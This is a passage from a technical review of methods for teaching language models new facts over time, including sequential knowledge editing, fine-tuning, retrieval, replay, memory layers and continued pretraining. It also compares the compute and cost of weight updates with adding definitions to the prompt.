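Independent updates can't show whether a model forgets earlier entities, because each copy of the model learns only one. They also make small side effects look harmless. Suppose every update erases 1% of what the model has learned. After one update, a test of 100 questions would show a drop of about one question, which looks like noise. After 100 successive updates, only 37% of the original knowledge would remain, and after 1,000, 0.004%. Real losses are less regular, but *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) also warns that small side effects accumulate over a sequence of edits and that later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

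Teaching facts in one batch is easier than teaching them in sequence because training can optimize the weights for all of them together. Distillation, for example, worked for 150 entities in one run. For targeted editing, the gap between batch and sequential updates is large. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 sequential edits, with sharp drops in edit success and general language ability, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. AlphaEdit may have done much better in the 2,000-edit test described earlier because those edits were made in only 20 updates of 100 each.

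A model can also retain earlier facts fairly well over a short sequence of batches. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that presents new facts in stories and distils reasoning about them into the model. When the model learned the facts in five successive batches, its accuracy on earlier batches fell gradually and modestly.

### Half a million changes to Wikidata

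*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer sequences. They compared snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and used GPT-3.5 to turn new and changed entries into questions. The test set, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight chronological steps of 27,000 to 122,000. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 82% of the questions wrong before any update.

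Many of WikiBigEdit's questions aren't about new entities, because Wikidata's editors also add old facts, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's teacher. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a model absorbs a large stream of facts of any age.

After each step, the experimenters asked the questions as taught, reworded, and in the style of a character such as a pirate or detective. They also asked questions about similar subjects, where the answers should have stayed the same, and questions that required combining two facts. For example, if podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, a model should be able to name the maker of the device that podcasts are named after.

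On Llama 2 7B, the accuracy of the targeted editors ROME, MEMIT and a variant of ROME collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, a targeted editor designed for longer sequences of edits, stores its changes in separate copies of a weight matrix and chooses between them for each question. It didn't break the model, but its accuracy fell steadily to the unedited model's level within 10,000 edits.

Ordinary fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter of rank 4 did better than any of these editors. It worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, but then its accuracy fell to the original model's level or below. The drop was largest on two-step questions and questions about unrelated facts. Larger adapters were often unstable.

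The gap between a few hundred edits and 100,000 facts overstates LoRA's advantage. ROME changes the weights separately for each fact, whereas Thede and colleagues trained the adapter for ten passes over all the questions in a step. The first three steps contain about 114,000 questions, so the adapter learned 100,000 facts in roughly three large updates. LoRA's advantage may come as much from this batching as from the method itself.

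Merging made fine-tuning more stable. After every step, the experimenters took a weighted average of the old and newly trained adapters, using a weight of 0.25. They presumably gave that weight to the new adapter, since merging slowed learning at first. In that case, an adapter value that went from 0.40 to 0.80 during a step would be 0.50 after merging. Merging limits how far a single step can move the adapter's values, and changes in different directions at different steps partly cancel.

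The merged adapter overtook the ordinary one after about 100,000 facts and continued to outperform the original model to the end of the test set. It showed very little forgetting, and training on later facts sometimes improved its answers about earlier ones. It performed best among the study's methods that change weights and add no work when the model answers a question, but it still fell far short of retrieval.

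### Retrieval from a growing store

For retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored all the question-answer pairs and put the two pairs with the most similar questions before each question asked. Accuracy on the original questions was almost perfect, nearly three times that of the targeted editors. It was 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions in the style of a character. Answering took at most twice as long, even with the whole test set in the store.

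This setup favours retrieval because the store contains the test questions with their answers. A question in its original wording matches a stored question exactly, and a reworded one only has to match another question. A store of definitions is harder to search because definitions aren't written around the questions people will ask. Fine-tuning also benefited from training on the test questions, since it used the same pairs, but the fine-tuned model had to recall the answers from its weights.

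Retrieval of older facts also got worse as the store grew. The existing entries hadn't changed, and the original questions still retrieved the right answers. But accuracy on reworded questions from earlier steps fell with each large batch, because more of the stored questions resembled the one asked. A name table might avoid some of this problem for new entities, since a question about one phone wouldn't bring up hundreds of similar phones unless they shared its name.

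Two-step questions barely improved. They don't name the middle entity, such as the iPod, so a similarity search has little to match against. The search found the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both in only 10% of cases. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did about as well as with only the first. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model that searches in two stages would probably do better.

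### Teaching twenty facts one at a time

The smaller experiment by O'Neill and colleagues shows more clearly how one fact displaces another. Besides running the single-update tests described earlier, they taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time. They trained a new rank-16 adapter for each fact and added it permanently to the weights before starting the next. After the twentieth fact, they asked new questions about the first nineteen.

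The table gives accuracy under strict grading. In the distillation runs, the teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt.

| How the model learned every fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, reverse KL | 31% |
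| 24 varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, repeated statements gave 2.9% and varied examples gave 36.8%, so the difference probably doesn't depend on the choice of facts. But even the best method lost more than half of the answers after twenty updates.

The 46% isn't directly comparable to the original model's earlier scores of 4% without the fact and 91% with it in the prompt, because those scores used lenient grading. A closer comparison is a separate test on twenty invented facts, in which the original model had the fact in its prompt and answered 83.3% of the harder questions correctly under strict grading.

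### Later training matters more than earlier training

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a fact lasts longer when the model learns it well initially. They taught the model one fact with either repeated statements or varied examples, then taught it ten more facts in either way. They repeated this for 24 initial facts, with three training runs for each. The table gives strict accuracy on the initial fact after all ten later updates.

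| Training for the initial fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the initial fact lowered it by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Developers therefore can't preserve a model's knowledge of an entity just by using varied examples when they first teach it, because a single later period of updates without them could make the model stop answering questions about that entity.

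How well a model uses a fact right after learning it gives some indication of how the training method will behave over a sequence of updates. Across 15 combinations of data, method and type of weight update, models that could state a new fact but not apply it also tended to retain less after twenty updates (correlation −0.68). Tests that check only recall after a single update would miss this warning sign.

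Repeated statements probably do so much damage because training on one sentence over and over teaches the model to produce that sentence in response to almost any question. For 54 combinations of a fact and a training run, a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about the fact. In 69% of its wrong answers, it gave something from a fact it had learned later.

A model can fail every question about an entity and still retain some information about it. The experimenters measured the log-probability of a standard statement of each fact before it was taught, just after, and at the end. For those same 54 combinations, the model kept a median of 69% of the gain. If training had raised a statement's log-probability from −40 to −10, for example, keeping 69% of the gain would leave it at about −19. The retained gain doesn't show that anyone can recover the answers,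 because the statement already contains the fact and the model only has to assign it a high probability.

To test whether the adapters interfered with one another, O'Neill and colleagues also added a penalty that pushed each new adapter to respond to different directions in the model's internal state than earlier adapters did. The penalty reduced the overlap from 0.0076, already tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.0029. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

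The experiment's main comparison doesn't control for the size of the weight updates. Twenty-four training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes usually cause more forgetting, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller changes. Most of the facts also contradict what the model already knew, which is less common with new entities.

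Varied examples didn't prevent wider damage either. After twenty updates, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Prepending still worked reasonably well, as the updated model answered 77.4% of the harder questions correctly when each taught fact was put back in the prompt. A developer whose updates have damaged a model can therefore still put definitions in the prompt, though the model uses them somewhat less well than before.

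### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier training data into each update. The weights then have to fit old facts as well as new ones, so training in sequence becomes more like training on all the facts together. Replay only partly helped in the biography experiments described earlier.

Replaying earlier definitions takes more training as entities accumulate. If a developer adds 1,000 entities one at a time and replays every earlier one each time, the model trains on 500,500 definitions instead of 1,000. Replaying a fixed number keeps each update the same size but protects each entity less. With 1,000 earlier entities and 50 replayed per update, each would be replayed only about once every 20 updates.

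The developer also has to protect more than the new entities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out that modern models go through several rounds of training, so replay has to preserve both general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. They consider replay increasingly difficult to use and propose changing fewer weights.

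### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a model with a memory layer in place of one of its feed-forward layers. The memory layer holds a million slots, each with a key and a value, and works much like attention. For every token, it compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four groups and adds up their values. The keys and values are ordinary trained weights, so they stay in the model between conversations.

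An update could train every slot that the new text uses, but some of those slots also help with grammar or common topics. Lin and colleagues therefore borrow a formula from document search to find slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely does. For slot i, the score is

(cᵢ / Σ cⱼ) × ln((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)),

where cᵢ counts how often the new text uses the slot, B is a number of batches of ordinary text, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. They used 1,000 batches of web text for comparison.

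Suppose the new text makes 10,000 lookups. A slot that accounts for 40 of them and appears in 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.004 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.018. A slot that accounts for 100 lookups but appears in 950 ordinary batches scores only 0.0005. Training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots.

Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score on that set fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods taught it the trivia about equally well. Even before this training, the version without a memory layer scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions.

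The experimenters used a gentler optimizer, the algorithm that sets each weight change, for sparse memory fine-tuning than for full fine-tuning and LoRA. This doesn't explain why sparse memory fine-tuning forgot less, because it also forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer. Switching full fine-tuning and LoRA to the gentler optimizer made them learn less.

These tests cover old knowledge better than recently taught entities. Lin and colleagues report a single score for all 1,000 trivia facts, so it isn't clear whether the model remembered the first facts less well than the last. They also tested a stream of 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with several generated versions of each. The older methods caused less forgetting there than on the trivia, but still more than sparse memory fine-tuning.

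A fact's paraphrases and its question typically had 100 to 500 slots in common. If facts couldn't share slots, a million slots would hold 2,000 to 10,000 facts. Facts can share slots, and memory layers can have up to 100 million of them, but this study didn't test a stream as long as WikiBigEdit, where much more overlap seems inevitable.

Most existing models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model by replacing three feed-forward layers. This discarded those layers' weights and made the model worse until it had some training on general instruction data. The model then learned new question-answer pairs quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. A different formula for choosing memory slots helped on one set of questions and slightly increased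 forgetting on another. Results from a model this small don't show how much knowledge a larger one would lose in the conversion.

*EngramEdit* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that look up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. It edits only selected vectors and penalises large changes to frequently used ones. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The method might suit new entities particularly well, because a new name may have vectors that little other text uses.

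### Editors built for long sequences

Other researchers have tried to make targeted editing itself more stable. In *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe that every edit slightly changes the model's internal states and gradients. An editor that uses these to calculate its next update can therefore start making changes of the wrong size.

UltraEdit keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the states and gradients from all edits so far. It converts each new value z to (z − μ)/σ before using it. If a value normally averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 0.3 becomes 1. If both figures later grew tenfold, 3 would also become 1, so the edit would stay about the same size. For each group of edits, UltraEdit then computes the weight change in one step,

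Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV,

where the rows of H are the internal states for the edits, V contains the desired changes based on the normalised gradients, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the update small.

H contains only the current edits, so this formula doesn't directly preserve earlier ones. The normalisation protects them indirectly. Still, Gu and colleagues report high accuracy on edited facts after up to two million edits. They also tested UltraEdit on WikiBigEdit and saw no collapse, so not every editor fails there as ROME, MEMIT and WISE do. UltraEdit was over seven times as fast as the best earlier method and could edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card.

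Accuracy on edited facts is a narrow measure, however, and Gu and colleagues didn't test the model more broadly after two million edits.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) addresses weight growth differently, by multiplying a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, whereas most editing methods add to the matrix. The multiplication acts like a rotation and doesn't change the matrix's overall size. After 4,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, earlier editing methods had deteriorated significantly, and this method preserved general abilities better.

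### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the model alternates between taking in new information and "sleeping", when it trains on text it has written itself. The technical details are from *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026).

The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that learn at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. A fast block picks up new information early but also overwrites it early. Before a fast block changes, the system saves what it knows in the next slower block:

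1. It computes the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes all the others.
3. It trains the new weights by distillation. The teacher is the model before the update, and the student is the model with the updated fast block and the new weights.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that the fast block had gained during earlier sleep periods.

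The old weights in the slower block stay the same, so saving new information there shouldn't overwrite old information. The second part of sleep, "dreaming", resembles the training on generated texts described earlier. The model writes several texts about a passage, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that improve its answers after a short training run on them. Behrouz and colleagues based dreaming on SEAL, an earlier method that teaches a model to write its own training data.

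The table gives the percentage of correct answers to SQuAD questions without the passage in the prompt.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The text generated by dreaming accounts for 13.2 of the 17.0 points gained on single passages, and the full framework scores only two to three points higher than SEAL. This test provides little evidence about forgetting, because the model learned the 200 passages together.

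Behrouz and colleagues tested sequential learning, but not on long streams of facts. In one test, a model learned to translate two languages in turn, Manchu and Kalamang. With three saving stages, it did almost as well on both as when it learned each separately, whereas with fine-tuning or cartridges it forgot at least one. In another test, a model had to sort texts, such as customers' banking queries, into a growing number of categories, and the framework did better than the alternatives. Both results are encouraging, but two languages make a very short sequence, and learning to sort texts into categories is different from learning facts such as who directed a film.

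Long sequences could also reach a capacity limit. Fast blocks can clear their extra weights after passing information on, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass its information, so its extra weights accumulate. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving space in the model in advance and activating it gradually, which fixes how much the model can hold. They don't report what happens when that space runs out.

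## When is an update cheaper than a longer prompt, and when must the work be redone?

A developer pays for a weight update once, but pays for a definition in the prompt each time a question uses it. The cheaper choice therefore depends on how many questions about the entity arrive before later training overwrites the update, the facts change, or the developer moves to a new model.

### A cost model

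For N new entities, the total cost of a method is

S + N·U + n·c,

where S is a setup cost paid once per model, U is the cost per entity, c is the extra cost per question, and n is the number of questions that need one of the entities. For prepending, S and U are close to zero, since someone has to write the definition whichever method the developer uses. For updates to the weights, c is zero. An update is therefore cheaper once the average entity has attracted more than

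(S/N + U)/c

questions, where c is the cost of prepending.

The calculation below counts arithmetic operations for a 40-token definition and a model with P parameters. It assumes that:

- a training token takes 6P operations (2P to read it and 4P to compute the weight changes), and a token in the prompt takes 2P;
- the texts are short enough to ignore attention;
- fine-tuning goes over the definition five times, as Onoe and colleagues did for their Wikipedia sentences;
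- finding the right definition costs nothing;
- an operation costs the same in training as in answering;
- the updated model answers as well as the prompted one.

The last assumption is the weakest, because updated models usually answer worse, especially when a question needs inference.

Fine-tuning then uses 5 × 40 × 6P = 1,200P of compute, and prepending uses 40 × 2P = 80P per question, so they break even at 15 questions. Onoe and colleagues used ten passes on the multiple-choice set, which would raise the break-even point to 30 questions.

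Distillation costs more because a model has to write the training text and a teacher has to read it. For the recipe of Padmanabhan and colleagues, suppose the model writes its own five continuations of 40 tokens:

- writing them, with the definition in the prompt each time: 5 × 80 × 2P = 800P
- one teacher pass over each definition and continuation: 5 × 80 × 2P = 800P
- five training passes by the student: 5 × 5 × 40 × 6P = 6,000P

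The total is 7,600P, or 95 questions. In one of their tests, using ten different continuations once each worked better, and this would take only 5,600P, or 70 questions.

The other methods fit the same model less exactly. ROME has to run the language model on about 50 short texts to find a key. At 12 tokens each, this takes 1,200P of compute, and ROME must also search for a value once for every fact in the definition. A hypernetwork like MEND needs one gradient from the definition, and one like Doc-to-LoRA only has to process it.

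| Method | Setup | Per entity | Break-even against uncached prepending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | – | 1,200P | 15 questions |
| Distillation | – | 7,600P | 95 questions |
| ROME | Statistics on old keys | Over 1,200P | Over 15 questions |
| MEND | Training the hypernetwork | About 240P | 3 questions, plus setup |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Training the hypernetwork | About 80P | 1 question, plus setup |

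The hypernetwork figures leave out the hypernetwork's own computation, which can be considerable.

### How caching changes the result

If the server has cached the definition, including it in the prompt adds far less than 80P FLOPs per question. The question and answer tokens still attend to the definition, but on Llama 3.1 8B, with a 69-token question and a 128-token answer, this takes about 4 GFLOPs instead of 640. The break-even point therefore rises from 15 to about 2,300 questions for fine-tuning and from 95 to about 14,700 for distillation.

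Customers see a smaller change because providers don't pass on the whole saving. With Anthropic's fortyfold discount on Claude Fable 5.2, the break-even points would be 600 and 3,800 questions if training were priced in proportion to its computation.

Prepending looks much worse if every definition goes into every prompt. With 1,000 definitions and no cache, fine-tuning on all of them breaks even with prepending after about nine questions in total, on any subject. With a cache, it takes about 2,300.

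With a working lookup, the average number of questions per entity can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 entities attract 10,000 questions, and half of the questions are about ten popular entities. Prepending definitions for every question takes 800,000P, and fine-tuning on every entity takes 1,200,000P. Fine-tuning on the popular ten and prepending definitions for the rest would take 412,000P, but the developer would have to know in advance which ten will be popular.

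At this scale, an hour of an engineer's time costs more than the whole difference between the methods. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 800,000P operations take one data-centre GPU about 16 seconds, assuming 400 trillion useful operations per second. Prepending 10,000 uncached definitions on Fable 5.2 costs $3.20.

### What the operation count leaves out

Training on one sentence five times works poorly, as the earlier experiments show. With 24 varied examples of 40 tokens each, as O'Neill and colleagues used for a single fact, writing and training would take about 9,600P, as much compute as prepending the definition to 120 questions. Park and colleagues generated 1,024 conversations for each news item. If these averaged 200 tokens, training on them once would take as much compute as prepending a definition about 15,000 times.

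Testing for side effects can take more compute than the update. Reading 1,000 test questions of 100 tokens each takes 200,000P, as much as reading 2,500 prepended definitions. A developer who updates in batches can run these tests once for many entities, but must repeat them for each entity taught on the day it appears. Replay also adds compute. Mixing 50 earlier definitions into each fine-tuning run raises the break-even point from 15 questions to 765.

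A company that serves many customers may also need a separate update for each one. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so 1,000 customers would need 16 TB. LoRA adapters of about 9 MB each would reduce that to 9 GB. Storing a thousand definitions per customer as text would take 160 MB in total.

Separate models are also slower to serve. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *PrefillShare* that differently fine-tuned models can't share a KV cache, even for identical prompts, because the cached values depend on the weights. Each model must process the prompt and store its own cache. In their tests, four fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B worked in turn on largely the same text. Having one frozen model process the prompt for all four let the server handle up to twice as many requests and cut the 95th-percentile response time by a factor of up to 4.5. Separate models would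 slow serving less for customers with unrelated prompts.

Woo and colleagues trained the four models to work from the frozen model's cache, and accuracy on mathematics, coding and tool use stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test new facts, which may be harder. The frozen model has never learned about a new entity, so its cached states for the name contain little that identifies it, and the fine-tuned part would have to supply everything about it.

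### Measured costs

Few studies report what an update cost in time or money, and they measured very different things.

| Update | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues: 40,000 generated documents about one fact | About $80 |
| Eyuboglu and colleagues: one cartridge for a long text, 8B model | About 4 GPU-hours |
| Charakorn and colleagues: ordinary distillation of one short passage, 2B model | Over 10 minutes |
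| Charakorn and colleagues: one Doc-to-LoRA adapter | Under a second, after about 960 GPU-hours of setup |
| Zhong and colleagues: one CLIK adapter for 2,048 tokens | 0.43 seconds, after setup |

For $80, a developer could prepend a 40-token definition to 250,000 questions on Claude Fable 5.2, or to 10 million if the definition were always cached. Most developers could manage with far fewer documents than Slocum and colleagues, who wanted their model to hold a false belief under pressure. But even a hundredth of the $80 would pay for 2,500 uncached definitions.

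Most of the compute a hypernetwork needs goes into setup. At the GPU speed assumed above, 960 GPU-hours is enough for a 2-billion-parameter model to read a 40-token definition nearly nine billion times, or an 8,000-token document about 43 million times. If one organisation trains a hypernetwork and many others use it, it could plausibly save as much compute on documents as its setup used, but this seems very unlikely for single sentences.

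LoRA saves less computation than its small number of trained weights suggests. It avoids computing changes for the frozen weights, which in theory saves about a third of the arithmetic. But Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found no measurable speedup over full training, though LoRA did save a lot of GPU memory.

### Correcting or deleting an entity

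To correct a definition kept as text, the developer changes a sentence and rebuilds any cache that contains it. Deleting the definition is just as simple, and the developer can check that it's gone.

Weights have no separate entry for each entity. A developer can train on the corrected fact, but the old one may remain in the weights, as it did after the edits that a mask could undo. The safer method is to restore a copy of the model from before the update and train it again without the faulty definition. If 150 entities were distilled together, removing one means repeating the work for the other 149, which takes about 1.1 million P, as much as prepending 14,000 definitions. If the updates were made in sequence, the developer has to repeat every later one.

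Unloading an adapter removes everything in it, so a developer can cleanly delete a single entity this way only if each entity has its own adapter. If the developer has merged the adapter into the model's weights, they need a saved copy of the adapter or the old model to undo the merge.

The number of training steps a correction takes also depends on how the model learned the older facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes extra training for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. After this training, updates that replaced an old fact took 1.3 times fewer steps than on the original model and 1.8 times fewer than on a model trained on the same records in random order. The two figures imply that training on the shuffled records made corrections slower than no extra training. A 1.3-fold saving would lower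 the break-even point only from 15 questions to about 12, so it matters more for large batches of corrections than for a single entity.

### When a new base model arrives

An adapter or edit works only with the weights it was made for. A new base model may have layers of a different size, and even if the sizes match, its internal states will represent things differently, so the developer has to repeat the update. Saved training texts can be reused, although distillation needs new teacher passes. The new model may already know some of the entities, so it makes sense to test it before teaching it all of them.

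A hypernetwork needs refitting too. Onoe and colleagues listed this as a drawback of MEND in 2023, and Devine and colleagues designed Internalizer to reduce the refitting needed. Parts specific to one base model make up no more than about 10% of Internalizer's parameters. The rest, the trunk, works at a fixed internal width and identifies each layer by its relative depth, so it can serve models of different sizes. This let Devine and colleagues move Internalizer from small models to DeepSeek v4 Flash.

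In a small test with 64-token documents, they compared reusing a pretrained trunk in this way with training a new hypernetwork from scratch for the large model. Both versions with a pretrained trunk passed 90% accuracy at predicting the document's next token, including the one that kept the trunk frozen and trained only the model-specific layers. The hypernetwork trained from scratch was still below 75% after the same number of steps.

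The full-scale move still took 64 H200 GPUs about three days, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours, and the final stage trained the whole hypernetwork, not just the model-specific tenth. Devine and colleagues didn't train a full-size hypernetwork from scratch, so it's unknown how much compute the move saved at that scale. They also describe PorTAL, a 2026 system that moves a task adaptation between models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and keeps about 98% of its benefit. But PorTAL needs a training run for every task, so it can't turn a new definition into an adapter in one pass.

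### How often developers replace their models

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a release date of June 9, 2026, and an earliest retirement date one year later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists earliest retirement dates for its other models. If those dates also fall one year after release, Anthropic released six Opus models between November 24, 2025 and September 22, 2026, or about one every 60 days. The table infers the Opus release months the same way. The cutoffs come from Anthropic's list for earlier models, its newer *Models overview*, and OpenAI.

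| Model | Release | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 |

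New releases don't always have new knowledge. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days. The results suggested that the Opus models from 4.7 to 5 came from one pretraining run that ended around December 2025. Opus 5 seemed to have no more knowledge than the models with a January cutoff, despite its published date of May 2026. Shankar calls these estimates speculative. Even if they're right, the models' later training differed, so an adapter made for one might not work on the next.

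By Shankar's estimate, Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model that could have had good knowledge of an entity that appeared in February 2026. A developer who moved to new models at that pace, and could train each one, would have taught the entity to four models in about seven months. Training four times instead of once raises the uncached break-even from 15 to 60 questions for fine-tuning and from 95 to 380 for distillation.

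Developers can wait longer, but not indefinitely if someone else hosts the model. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to a retired model fail. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after the date in the model's name. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched on Amazon's Bedrock service on September 8, 2026, and will stay there for at least a year. A developer who runs an open-weight model can keep it for as long as it remains useful.

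A new base model can remove the need to teach public entities, but a company's internal projects and unreleased products shouldn't appear in public training text, so every new model will need their definitions again.

### Continuing pretraining or starting again

The developer of a base model can also choose between training a new one from scratch and continuing to train the old one on recent text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, calls continued pretraining the more practical option when computation is limited. The largest comparison of the two, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), used web pages collected in 114 monthly batches from May 2013 to July 2024.

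They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on about 2.9 billion tokens for each later month. In the version that worked best overall, half of these later tokens were new and half came from earlier months, and the peak learning rate declined over the years. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years. The continued model used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven others together used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

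On web pages from earlier months, the continued model had practically the same perplexity as the retrained models. On pages from the current month, its perplexity was lower than theirs, at 1.6% above the final retrained model's, compared with 3.8% for the retrained series, whose latest model could be almost two years old. Replaying older data was essential, since training on only new data with a simpler schedule left perplexity on older months 8.5% above the final model's.

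The 2.6-fold saving applies to keeping a model up to date for eleven years. The last of the seven models was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued model, so a developer who needed a single model in July 2024 would have done better to start from scratch. The model trained from scratch also scored slightly higher on 22 general tasks, 50.6 against 49.3.

The test closest to new entities measured perplexity on proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had changed. The continued model's perplexity was 2.7% above the final model's, compared with 3.6% for the retrained series, and it would have done about as well without replay. Replay hurt on documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing software library, because it devoted some of the training to pages from before the library existed. It helped on documentation for the older NumPy. Li and colleagues measured only perplexity in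 these domains, so the results don't show whether the model could answer questions about what it had read.

Öncel and colleagues trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then asked them true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, and the average score across all six rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on older events also rose slightly, and the average on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01.

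Those averages combine many gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about recent events, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Across all runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of this is probably noise, since a model that guesses between true and false can change its answer without learning or forgetting anything.

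Training on six billion carefully selected tokens worked about as well as training on 40 billion less selective ones for two of the three models tested on both. In the two models whose progress was tracked, performance levelled off in the first third of training. Six billion tokens is about 0.04% of what Llama 3.1 8B originally trained on. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, training on that many takes about 200 GPU-hours. That is as much computation as reading a 40-token definition 450 million times, so it only makes sense for refreshing a model's general knowledge.

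Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these collections were new, so the training text included much accidental replay. That may explain why Öncel and colleagues saw so little overall forgetting, but they also updated each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues ran 113 updates. Öncel and colleagues recommend repeating short runs every few months, but this could work less well over several years.

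Continued pretraining also produces a base model that still needs assistant training. Öncel and colleagues repeated that training for two models, and both retained the new knowledge after the instruction stage. A further stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others, improved OLMo 2's scores on news questions but slightly lowered Llama's.
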